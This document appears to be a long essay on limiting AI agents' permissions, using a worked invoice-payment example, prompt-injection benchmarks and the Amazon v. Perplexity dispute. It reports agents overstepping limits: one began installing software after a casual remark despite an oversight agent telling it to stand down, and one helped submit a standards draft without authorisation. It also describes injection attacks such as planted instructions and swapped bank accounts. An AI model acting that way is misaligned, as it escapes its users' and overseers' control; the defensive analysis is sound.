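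Good results against attackers do not solve this problem. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, wanted more independent confirmation. Even with no permission checks, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the result is stronger evidence about the models than about the reviewer.

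### What can a person usefully approve?

If software can't determine what a vague request covers, it can ask the user. Most agents have asked about one call at a time, with poor results. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%.

Most permission prompts concern safe commands, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. To test whether people would refuse a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked the same commands 89% of the time. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

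The testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. But these limitations don't easily explain the decline over a session, which also fits what users report. In a survey of 107 software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, but 20.6% said they approve by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

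Some approval prompts don't give even a careful reader enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which users had switched on automatic approval and 31 in which the prompt did not explain the effect. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but a user who approves it is approving whatever code the file contains.

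Clearer prompts help, though less than one might hope. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, described in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan compared three arrangements:

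| How the participant gave permission | Prompts per person | Excess actions blocked | Excess actions approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Set "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

Requiring approval for every action worked best here but badly in Anthropic's experiment, probably because 18 plain sentences are easier to judge than dozens of technical commands. In the second arrangement, the model referred all seven excess actions to the participant, who approved nearly half of them. If the model had blocked actions instead of referring them, none of the seven would have gone ahead, but it would also have blocked three actions that the task needed.

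The result of the third arrangement counts against settling permissions in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. Yan could not establish why they then approved more, and their choices in the study had no real consequences. The rules also covered broad categories such as "spend money". Someone unwilling to set one rule for all spending might still be willing to decide in advance about three invoices from one printer.

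The hope behind approving a task once is that people can judge it from a description before work begins. The best evidence is that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual requests, so they evidently do read plans. But they may reject a plan because it is bad engineering, and Anthropic's figure does not show whether they notice when a plan would give the agent too much authority. Salerno and colleagues offer some indirect support, since 67.3% of their respondents said they were less willing to approve a request that did not fit the task, which they can only judge if they know what the task is.

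Companies have meanwhile moved towards letting a model decide. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 research proposals and five commercial agents, and found that the commercial products often make users choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that they can barely inspect or control. By 12 November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

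This is probably right for routine calls, because people review them poorly. Going further and treating a user's past approvals as standing consent would be a mistake. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studied how people make permission decisions to predict later ones. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, and a system that learned from tired users would approve too much.

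### Look first, then ask

A user does not have to choose between describing the whole task at the start and approving every call. Zhou and Zhang propose staged authorisation, in which the agent first receives limited permission to explore, then looks for a plan within its grant and requests anything further separately. For "sort out what we owe Harrow Print", it could work like this:

1. The employee lets the assistant search the accounts mailbox for messages from Harrow Print and check whether the company is trading. It cannot pay anyone.
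2. The assistant reports that it has found three unpaid March invoices, for £1,900, £1,650 and £1,200.
3. It asks for permission to pay those invoices, to the account in the company's supplier records, by Friday.
4. The employee approves, changes or refuses the request. The bank receives the approved limits with the token.

By the third step, the vague request has become precise, and the employee has one decision to make about the part that is hard to undo. Carrying out that decision may take several tool calls, and Zhou and Zhang would let one approval cover them all. Sharma and Grossman's AC4A, described earlier, supports a similar exchange. When AC4A refuses a call, the agent can tell the user exactly which access it lacked.

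Users seem to like this order. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98.1% of practitioners were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. They should be a little more cautious, because reading also carries risks. The assistant may learn about a colleague's illness during the first step, and refusing a later step won't undo that. It may also read text planted by a thief, which could then shape the request in the third step. The approval screen should therefore show the employee where each detail came from.

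### Settling a detail or widening the grant

Staging reduces interruptions only if the assistant can settle small questions itself. Zhou and Zhang distinguish resolving a choice within a grant from expanding the grant. In their example, a user lets an agent send a summary to a partner's authorised contact, and a trusted directory identifies that person as Alice. Looking her up only settles a detail the user left open. If a document then contains an instruction to copy in Bob, following it would add a recipient the user never authorised.

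The agent can settle a detail with good evidence, such as the directory entry, but widening the grant requires a decision from someone with the authority to make it. A document can be accurate, relevant and trustworthy about facts without having the authority to approve anything.

In the Harrow Print task, finding the invoice numbers or choosing which company register to consult only fills in a detail of what the employee approved. Paying into a new bank account would go beyond that approval, even if the letter announcing the change is genuine. A fourth March invoice for £50 is a harder case. It would bring the total to exactly the £4,800 ceiling, but the employee asked for three invoices, so the assistant should ask before paying it.

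Agents can also mistake a casual remark for an expansion of their permissions. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that had been recommending software to the head of a research project. The project head said "continué", which they normally used to mean "keep talking". The agent replied "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and began at once, although a second, oversight agent had told it to stand down. In many of auto mode's misses, the reviewing model similarly treats something that resembles consent as approval for a different action.

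An agent requesting a wider grant should therefore name the addition and wait for an answer about that addition specifically. Salerno and colleagues add that users need a way to say whether a refusal applies to one action or to the whole approach. Otherwise, an agent refused permission to email the payroll file might try to upload it somewhere instead.

### The general-warrant objection

Supporters of tool limits can reply that all of this depends on a decent description of the task, which most people will not write. An instruction like "Sort out our suppliers" then works like a general warrant, and the model, like the officer carrying it, decides what it covers. A list of tools at least excludes the payroll file, however vaguely the employee writes. The 81% miss rate on ambiguous requests is strong evidence for this objection.

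One reply is that tool lists can be just as vague. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which in effect allows almost any command. People who won't take the time to describe a task often won't write a narrow tool list either.

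That reply shows only that both methods can fail. A better reply is that a vague description should let the agent look but not act, as in staged authorisation. The company can also limit every task to a fixed outer list of tools, as Zhu and Wang's gateway does. Supporters of tool limits are then partly right, because the outer list has to be good enough to contain the damage when the description fails.

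The objection still holds for tasks that never become precise, such as "keep our suppliers happy this month". No set of payments or messages completes such a task, so the employee has nothing exact to approve, and a tool list with low limits is safer. The objection is much weaker for work that ends in a few identifiable actions, like paying invoices, because the assistant can usually state them before it carries them out.

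### An experiment that would settle it

Zhou and Zhang outline a benchmark that would give each task an explicit grant of permissions and check the agent's recorded actions against independent rules, accepting any plan that stays within the grant. It would also count permissions the agent never used, since these could still be misused. This would test the software well, but the disagreement is largely about what people can describe and approve, so the experiment also needs human participants.

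Researchers could collect several hundred requests exactly as office workers wrote them, including jobs that take an agent several hours. Before the agent started, each worker would privately record which outcomes they would and would not accept. The researchers would then randomly assign each request to a standing tool list, a single approval of the task, staged approval or review by a model, keeping the agent and its outer limits the same throughout. They would also add a permission the task did not need to some of the proposed grants, to see whether people removed it.

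The results should include the unauthorised actions the system allowed, the acceptable ones it refused, the tasks completed and the minutes of attention each method required. If workers removed the unnecessary permissions and staged approval allowed fewer unauthorised actions for the same amount of finished work, the case for activity limits would be strong. If workers approved grants with unnecessary permissions as readily as Claude Code users approve prompts, companies would do better to focus on the tool list.

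## Whether limits hold across services, agents and retries

A mail provider can enforce a tool-scoped permission such as "may send mail" by itself. But no single company can enforce an activity-scoped permission for the Harrow Print task, because the task runs through a bank, a mail provider and a search company, and none of them sees all of it.

### From "send this to Alice" to "send mail"

Zhou and Zhang show how the limits on a permission can be lost before they reach the service that should enforce them. For example, a user may let an agent send one summary to Alice. The agent's software correctly records that the agent may send only that summary and only to Alice, but then obtains a token that grants general permission to send mail. If the agent addresses a message to Bob, the mail server correctly accepts the token as valid and delivers the message, because it never received the limits.

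To prevent this, every effect that the controls allow must also be an effect that the approved policy allows. In slightly changed notation:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ Allowed(P)

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of tokens and rules that implement it. E(M(P)) is everything those tokens and rules would let the agent do. The function α translates each effect into the policy's terms, for example from a request to the mail server into "send this summary to Bob". Allowed(P) is the set of effects the policy permits.

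In the example, Allowed(P) contains a single effect, sending the summary to Alice. The general token would also let the agent send the summary to Bob or the payroll file to Alice, so the condition fails even if the agent never does either. Controls that are too strict still meet the condition, though they may block useful work.

The company could fix the problem in the example by using a mail service that accepts tokens specifying the recipient and content. It could also put a gateway in front of the mail server to check each message, but this works only if the agent can't use the token to reach the server another way.

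Software can test the condition automatically only if the policy and the tool descriptions use a restricted formal language and α never understates what a call affects. A tool's behaviour may also change while its name and inputs stay the same. If a file converter starts sending documents to an outside company, a check based on its old description would miss the new disclosure. Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts", which list the data a tool may send, who may receive it and what changes the tool may make, but someone has to keep these lists up to date.

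Limits can also fail when a permission isn't bound to a specific request. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, describes a deployed system that signed the permissions and the request separately. An adversary attached a different request to a valid set of permissions. The flaw was fixed by using a single signature to cover both documents.

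### Two agents, one purchase

Some limits depend on what has already happened, which a token can't show by itself. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user authorises an agent to buy one item. The agent passes the job to two purchasing agents and lets each buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items.

Attenuation does not prevent this, because it restricts each agent's limit but not the sum. If L is the original limit and two agents receive limits a₁ and a₂:

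a₁ ≤ L and a₂ ≤ L, but a₁ + a₂ can be as high as 2L

Two helpers that each held a token for the full £4,800 could therefore spend £9,600. The office assistant could instead divide the money, giving one helper £1,900 and the other £2,850. The helpers would not need to coordinate, but neither could use what the other left unspent. The company would still need to know that the assistant had not given out the same £1,900 twice. If the assistant can narrow a token without contacting the bank, the bank can't tell whether that has happened.

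Bucci and colleagues warn that banning delegation leads agents to share their full credentials, because they can't pass on a narrower permission. They also point out that an agent with several grants may combine them to do more than any single grant was meant to allow.

Zhou and Zhang's remedy is a shared record in which each agent reserves part of the limit before it acts. For the Harrow Print payments, it could work like this:

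1. The record starts with £4,800 available.
2. The first helper asks to pay £1,900. The software confirms that enough money is left and sets the £1,900 aside, which leaves £2,900.
3. The second helper reserves £1,650, which leaves £1,250.
4. If either helper now asks for another £1,650, the software refuses.

Checking the balance and reserving the money must be one indivisible step. Otherwise both helpers could see the same £1,900 available and both spend it.

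### A payment that may have gone through

Suppose the assistant asks the bank to pay the £1,900 invoice and gets no reply. The payment may have failed, or it may have gone through and the confirmation may have been lost. If the assistant tries again, the bank could pay Harrow Print twice.

The spending record would not stop this by itself. After the first reservation, £2,900 would still be available, enough for a second payment of £1,900. Only £1,000 would then remain, and the software would refuse to pay the two invoices the company still owed.

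The usual solution is a request identifier that stays the same across attempts. If the bank supports duplicate detection, it recognises the identifier on the second attempt and does not pay again. Zhou and Zhang explain that this method is less reliable with agents because an ordinary program repeats the same request after a timeout, while an agent may change its plan. It might split the £1,900 into two payments of £950 or switch to a company card, and the new requests would not match the old one.

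Fixed software could base the identifier on the invoice rather than on the agent's request. The bank would then recognise a split payment as an attempt to pay the same invoice. This would not help if the assistant switched to the card, because the card company has no access to the bank's list of identifiers. The bank and the card company would have to check the same record.

A service may also ignore a duplicate request without confirming that the original succeeded. The assistant's software would then have to ask the bank whether the first payment went through, and keep the £1,900 reserved until it had an answer. Releasing the money early would let another agent spend funds that might already have left the account.

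### What revocation cannot undo

The employee may also change their mind. What they can still prevent by withdrawing the grant depends on how far the work has gone:

| What has happened | Effect of withdrawing the grant | What else the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant has not yet read a file | Prevents the read | Nothing, if the file server checks the current grant |
| The assistant has stored a copy | Prevents further reads, but the copy remains | Controls on using and sharing the copy |
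| The assistant has submitted a payment | Blocks a retry, but may not stop the payment | The bank's help in cancelling it |
| The recipient has the message | Cannot recall the information | A decision about what to do next |

Some overlap is unavoidable, because a payment request and its cancellation can be in transit at the same time. Bucci and colleagues therefore want services to check the current state of a grant immediately before they act. If a service can't complete that check, it should normally refuse the request, though emergency systems may need an exception. Refusing is sensible in the office assistant's case, because paying a printer an hour late does much less harm than losing £1,900.

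With several agents, a token is also more likely to outlast the task. If one helper pays the last invoice and nobody tells the other, the second helper's token still passes every check. Bucci and colleagues call this failure "ghost execution".

### TraceGrant: a record of what remains to be done

*TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these remedies. Before the agent reads any outside text, a language model turns the user's request into a contract that specifies what the agent may do, which steps it must complete, where each important detail may come from, and how to confirm that a step has worked. Fixed software rejects the contract if these parts are inconsistent.

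During the task, a ledger records which steps are complete, how many calls remain, and which pieces of evidence the software has accepted. A payment would go through these stages:

1. The agent proposes the payment. The software checks that this step is due, that the recipient and amount have acceptable sources, and that the contract allows another call.
2. The software issues a single-use certificate for that exact payment. The certificate does not cover a different amount or recipient.
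3. Sending the payment uses up the certificate. A retry needs a new decision based on the updated ledger.
4. The software compares the result with the certificate. It marks the step as complete only if the tool used the approved details and the payment succeeded.

The agent can't have the whole task accepted as finished until every required step has this kind of support.

Liao and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB), with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent:

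| Test | Measure | No defence | TraceGrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attack cases | Attacks that succeeded | 9.64% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, 949 attack cases | User's task completed under attack | 73.10% | 77.32% |
| ASB, 400 attack cases | Attacks that succeeded | 85.00% | 0% |
| ASB, 400 attack cases | User's task completed under attack | 42.00% | 83.00% |

When there was no attack, task completion fell from 85.28% to 80.71% on AgentDojo and from 84.00% to 80.50% on ASB.

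These zeros are weak evidence about the ledger. The ASB attacks add a malicious tool, but TraceGrant records its list of permitted tools before that tool appears, so the contract could never include it. On AgentDojo, turning off the per-call checks raised the attack success rate only to 0.76%.

In a smaller but more informative stress test, the researchers took valid calls from 21 AgentDojo tasks, introduced one fault into each and submitted them directly to the checking software. They used the same contract with and without the checks.

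| Fault in the call | Refused with the checks | Refused without them |
|---|---|---|
| A detail comes from the wrong source | 100% | 16.7% |
| The action goes beyond the task | 100% | 16.7% |
| The step comes too early | 100% | 11.8% |
| The call repeats a finished action | 100% | 0% |

A written limit on repeats was useless unless software checked the ledger before each call. These checks did not hinder legitimate retries and corrections. Agents succeeded in 80.0% of those cases with the checks and 75.0% without them.

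In another set of cases, tools failed, used the wrong details or left work unfinished. The full system confirmed results and accepted no false claims that a task was complete. When it instead treated every call as successful once sent, its false acceptance rate was 58.2%.

TraceGrant depends on a correct contract and on authentic data in the sources it accepts. Liao and colleagues compared its contracts for 97 tasks with reference versions prepared by human annotators and found that none was too permissive and five were too strict. But if a thief had changed Harrow Print's account number in the company's supplier records, TraceGrant could still allow the payment.

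The larger gap is that one trusted system held the ledger, made the decisions and ran the tools. If separate services split these jobs, the certificates would need protection against forgery and reuse, and each service would have to use up a certificate in the same step as it updated the ledger. The experiments support keeping a shared record inside one company's gateway, but they do not show that a bank and a card company could maintain one jointly.

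### How far standards have come

Separate companies need a common format before they can enforce the limits on a single task. Several candidate formats come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth. The table is based on Bucci and colleagues' account of what existing standards and drafts provide.

| Standard or draft | What it carries | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
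| Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) | Task details, as the user approved them at the start | Rules for withdrawing permission when the purpose ends |
| AAuth, an internet draft by Dick Hardt | The task itself, as a "mission" | Attenuation from one agent to the next |
| Transaction tokens | A link to one specific transaction | Rules for when the wider task ends |
| ZCAP and UCAN | Access to resources, which can only narrow as agents pass it on | The state of the task |
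| Shared Signals Framework and its CAEP profile | News of changes, such as a withdrawn permission | An agreed source of news about the task |

AAuth comes closest to an activity-scoped permission because it separates a task's lifetime from a token's. Renewing a token overnight should not restart a task that ended the previous afternoon. But AAuth lacks attenuation, the ability to narrow permissions as they are passed on, which is a serious weakness when an agent hands work to others. ZCAP and UCAN support attenuation but don't separate task and token lifetimes. Bucci and colleagues conclude that no existing framework fully specifies what a service must check when an agent acts.

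Their own draft is a list of requirements rather than a protocol, so it carries no tools, task details or history. In it, they ask standards bodies to specify that check and to make permissions expire with the task. They also ask for a signal showing whether the person behind the grant can still direct or stop the agent. The signal would range from normal to temporarily unavailable to permanently incapacitated, and software would infer the person's state from signs such as how quickly and regularly they respond.

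Such a signal could protect an elderly person whose agent manages their savings. It would be excessive for three invoices, because an employer would have to monitor the employee's behaviour to decide whether to pay a printer. A Friday deadline and a named colleague who can cancel the task would be enough, with much less surveillance.

Bucci and colleagues also describe how an AI agent and a human wrote a formal IETF draft about this gap in delegated authority, then submitted it through an open GitHub route without the working group's authorisation. The records showed a valid contributor, but no system checked whether the group wanted the submission.

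### Amazon v. Perplexity: when the platform objects

A service may have its own rules about agents, whatever the user has approved. The leading dispute concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon for a user. The Assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the site.

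Amazon told Perplexity before and after Comet's launch that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. The companies disagreed mainly about whether Comet should identify itself when the Assistant was active, since this would let Amazon block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law at issue in *Van Buren*, and a similar California law.

The trial judge sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026 and ordered a temporary ban. She found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission, even if the customers had given theirs, according to *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that an earlier appeals decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), similarly let a platform shut out another company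 even though users had willingly shared their log-ins with that company.

Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant, so Perplexity is responsible for its visits. In a public statement, Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also complained of a worse shopping experience and security risks.

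Perplexity replied that only the user's computer contacts Amazon, and that the Assistant has no intentions apart from the user's. It compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a delivery address. It also argued that people have a right to "an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf", as quoted by Customer Experience Dive. In a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity said that login details stay on the user's device and accused Amazon of wanting to protect its advertising.

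On 4 August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted the ban in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026). The judges held that the user accesses Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool, and that Perplexity's screenshots and instructions did not amount to access by Perplexity. Because the statute is mainly a criminal law, the court resolved doubts about its meaning against liability. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers accomplices to a crime.

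The court did not decide whether a user's permission overrides a platform's refusal, because it found that Perplexity probably did not access Amazon's computers. Smith limited the ruling to its facts and left open whether a company might control an agent so closely that the company itself gains access. An office assistant that logs in to a shop from its maker's servers could therefore raise a different question. The court added that Amazon can still regulate customers' access through its terms of service.

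Amazon asked the full appeals court to restore the ban, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, says the new approach relies on contract law instead of hacking law.

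Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. Customers saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was breaking the conditions they had accepted. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says the agent cannot see passwords.

Anyone writing a grant is safest assuming that an operation needs permission from both the user and the service. The user can't waive Amazon's terms, and Amazon can't tell that the user set a £50 limit. Agents should identify themselves and accept a refusal, because a service can't apply its rules to visitors it can't recognise. Identification also disadvantages users, since a platform could use it to block a rival's agent for commercial reasons.

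### What one service can check, and what needs a shared record

A single service can enforce more than a list of tools, provided it receives the details:

| Limit | Who can check it | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Tool or resource | The service that owns it | A valid token |
| Exact payee and amount | The bank | The details of that payment |
| Total spent from one account | The bank | Its own record of payments |
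| Whether a website accepts agents | The website | That the visitor is an agent |
| Total spent through several services | A gateway or shared record | Every payment and reservation |
| No repeats after a change of tool | A gateway or shared record | Which invoices are paid or pending |
| What recipients can infer | A gateway or shared record | What the agent has read and sent |

The company can avoid a shared record for the three Harrow Print payments by sending them all through one bank. Separate services would have to exchange information, some of it private. If the record were kept outside the company, whoever runs it could see which suppliers the company uses, when it pays them and when it runs out of money.

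Services do not need to see the whole record. The bank could ask whether it may pay £1,900 under a numbered task and get only a yes or no, though a refusal on grounds of cost would still show the bank that less than £1,900 remained. A gateway inside the company would keep the full record away from outsiders, but it can enforce limits only on requests that pass through it.

Aggregate limits, including disclosure budgets, require the most sensitive record because it has to cover what the agents have already disclosed. This log could bring together facts that the company wants to keep apart. Storing labels instead of full messages would reduce that risk but make some inferences harder to detect. The company can delete a payment's identifier soon after the bank confirms the outcome and no retry is possible, but it has to keep a record of a disclosure for as long as the recipient could combine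 the disclosed information with something new.

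## A worked permission that combines the three limits

A company can layer all three limits so that a call goes ahead only if it passes every one. The tool list sets an outer boundary that stays the same from week to week. Within that boundary, the activity limit grants only what one task needs. The aggregate limit restricts combinations of calls that would each be acceptable alone. It is the hardest of the three to enforce, so it should cover only a few combinations that the company can name in advance.

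### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare has published a design of this kind. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* starts from the rule that permission for one action does not carry over to the next. Software checks every action against the agent's identity, its task and what it has already accessed during that task.

Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers every night and posts a summary for the finance team. It can also contact the processor's support desk about certain problems. A run goes like this:

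1. The company has already approved a template for the task. When a run starts, software removes anything that the person or service behind it is not allowed to do. What remains is the most the agent can do for the next ten minutes.
2. The agent's software receives a credential that expires with the task. The credential works only with a secret key that the model never sees.
3. The agent requests the processor's report, which company policy classifies as protected. The software holds the report back while it removes the agent's access to the processor and the support desk. It releases the report only after every control has confirmed the change.
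4. A ledger entry contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do this and the software refuses. A separate network control blocks direct connections to the support desk.
5. The agent posts its summary in a fixed format that has room for a status and some totals but no free text.

Silverlock calls the third step the Trust Ratchet, because the agent's abilities can only shrink during a task. Even a person can't restore them. Work that needs a removed ability has to start as a new, separately authorised task.

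The Trust Ratchet is a simple aggregate limit. The agent had permission to read the report and to contact the support desk, and the danger came from contacting the desk after reading the report. The ratchet is much easier to enforce than a rule about what a message implies, since the software only has to detect that the agent has requested a protected report.

The Agent Access Model is a reference architecture from Cloudflare, which sells the kind of network platform that could run it. Silverlock reports no tests and acknowledges that the design cannot stop leaks through an approved destination that an attacker has taken over, and that broad restrictions will block harmless work. Silverlock also leaves open how one agent should serve several people with different permissions.

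### Tests of similar designs

Other researchers have tested parts of this approach. The eight checks in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, described earlier, covered credentials tied to a task and a secret key. *AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) tested a system that combines more of the layers. Before each call, software checks the tool, the declared purpose, the source of important details, the steps that must come first and any forbidden combination of permissions. If the call passes, it issues a short-lived token for that call. In the paper's banking policy, a token for sending money works once and expires after 30 seconds.

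They used AgentDojo and InjecAgent, a collection of 1,054 attack cases:

| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | Attacks that succeeded with AgentCap | Drop in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

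These are good results, though each comes from a single run, and the researchers could read the test tasks before writing the policies. Some of the remaining attacks succeeded because the policy did not require a trusted source for the detail that the attacker changed. A grant for payments therefore has to list the payee's account number among the details that must come from a trusted source.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) provides the closest test of a list of forbidden combinations. Its system records which kinds of action an agent has taken and refuses any call that would complete a forbidden set, such as reading confidential data and then sending something outside the company. With a complete list, it blocked all 544 data-theft cases in InjecAgent. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the thefts succeeded.

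Muruaga recommends writing the list in four steps:

1. Sort the tools into kinds of action, such as reading and sending outside.
2. List the outcomes that must never happen.
3. For each outcome, forbid the smallest combination of actions that produces it.
4. Check that every outcome has a rule.

The lists were short, with three to nine forbidden pairs for each area of work and up to eight longer sequences. But the fourth step cannot reveal an outcome that nobody listed. With the full system, agents also completed fewer AgentDojo tasks: 8.6 percentage points fewer when the test simulated a person approving high-impact calls, and 13.9 points fewer when the software refused them.

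### The Harrow Print grant, field by field

The outer layer of the office assistant's permission is the six-line tool list from earlier: read the accounts mailbox, email colleagues, read the invoices folder, search the web, view one company account, and pay from it. Most of the permission comes from the employee's instruction, and the rest comes from company policy.

The policy has to cover something the employee doesn't know. Suppose the company is secretly considering buying Harrow Print, and only its directors are aware of the plan. The complete grant could look like this:

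| Field | Terms |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay Harrow Print's three March invoices if it is still trading, and report to the finance manager |
| Objects | Invoices HP-301 (£1,900), HP-302 (£1,650) and HP-303 (£1,200) |
| Operations | Check on the web that Harrow Print is trading; find and read the three invoices; look for earlier payments in the company account; pay each invoice once, after the trading check; send one summary |
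| Payee source | The account number in the company's supplier records, and no other source |
| Ceiling | £4,800 in total, across all payment methods and helper agents |
| Recipient | The finance manager, at the address in the staff directory, with no copies |
| Expiry | When the summary goes out or at 5 p.m. on Friday, whichever comes first |
| Unrelated material | Match the sender and invoice number before opening a message; do not repeat, store or forward anything else, except to report an emergency |
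| Sensitive combinations | (a) No message outside the finance team may combine unpaid bills with bank balances. (b) Once the assistant has viewed the company account, it cannot search the web for the rest of the task. (c) Within any 12 months, the company's agents may not search the web for the accounts, the directors and the secured debts of the same supplier |
| Log | Each call, the person it was for, the data it read or changed, where it sent anything, and each layer's decision |

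**Payee and recipient.** The payee field follows IntentCap's principle that only one source can set each detail, so an email can't replace the account number. The recipient needs similar care because the employee wrote "the finance manager" instead of an address. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that looks up phrases such as "my manager" in a manually maintained directory. If the directory has no match and the request doesn't contain the address, the system blocks the call or asks the user.

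**Ceiling.** British banks already have a format for some of these terms. Under Open Banking's *Variable Recurring Payments*, guidance for apps that make repeated payments from a customer's account, the customer agrees to a named payee and account, a maximum per payment and per period, and an expiry date. Open Banking treats later payments as consented to if the payee is fixed and the limits are clear. A bank could enforce similar terms for Harrow Print without learning anything else about the task. The terms would not identify the invoice being paid, so the company's own gateway has to check that.

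**Expiry.** The grant lasts until Friday at the latest, but each payment token should last only seconds, as in AgentCap.

Rule (b) is a version of the Trust Ratchet. It still applies after the assistant closes the bank records, because the figures remain in the model's input. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes the same kind of lasting restriction and notes that it can block legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project. Here, the assistant would have to finish checking that Harrow Print is trading before it looked at the account.

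Rule (c) protects the takeover plan, but it doesn't mention Harrow Print. If it did, anyone who read the grant could guess that this supplier was special. Parkinson and colleagues recognise a similar problem in their design, where the cost an agent sees for using a resource can reveal that the resource is sensitive.

**Log.** Silverlock recommends collecting the log from the software that enforces the limits, because an attacker can influence the model's own account of what it did. The log should distinguish reading data from changing it, since an agent that has read 10,000 records poses a different risk from one that has altered them. The log can usually omit message text.

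### Eleven proposed calls

The table shows eleven calls run through the layers in order, with each layer's separate decision on each call. In this example, the first two web searches show that Harrow Print is still trading.

| Proposed call | Tool list | Activity limit | Aggregate limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the whole accounts mailbox for "payment" | Allows | Refuses | Allows | Refused |
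| 2. Search the web for Harrow Print's accounts | Allows | Allows | Allows | Goes ahead |
| 3. Search the web for its directors | Allows | Allows | Allows | Goes ahead |
| 4. Search the web for its secured debts | Allows | Allows | Refuses | Refused |
| 5. Pay £1,900 to a new account number found in an email | Allows | Refuses | Allows | Refused |
| 6. Pay £1,900 to the account in the supplier records | Allows | Allows | Allows | Goes ahead |
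| 7. Pay £1,650 to the same account | Allows | Allows | Allows | Goes ahead |
| 8. Pay £1,200 to the same account, for a total of £4,750 | Allows | Allows | Allows | Goes ahead |
| 9. Pay the £1,900 invoice again, for a total of £6,650 | Allows | Refuses | Allows | Refused |
| 10. Email the summary to the finance manager and copy in an outside consultant | Refuses | Refuses | Allows | Refused |
| 11. Email the summary to the finance manager only | Allows | Allows | Allows | Goes ahead |

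The first call is too broad because it would return messages about every supplier.

The assistant doesn't have to work out whether the fifth call is an attack or a genuine change of bank. It can report the new account number to the finance manager, who can call the printer on a phone number the company already has. If the change is genuine, someone authorized to update the supplier records can do so.

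The ninth call breaks two terms, because the invoice has already had its one payment and the total would exceed the £4,800 ceiling. The one-payment term matters more, because the ceiling would have allowed the assistant to repeat the payment immediately after the sixth call, when the total would have been only £3,800. Software can enforce either term only with the shared record of payments described earlier, which should identify each payment by its invoice number.

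The combined permission allowed six of the eleven calls and refused five. The tool list alone would have refused only one of those five, and the aggregate limit alone would have refused only a different one, so each would have allowed ten calls. The activity limit alone would have allowed seven, including one it should have refused, the search for secured debts.

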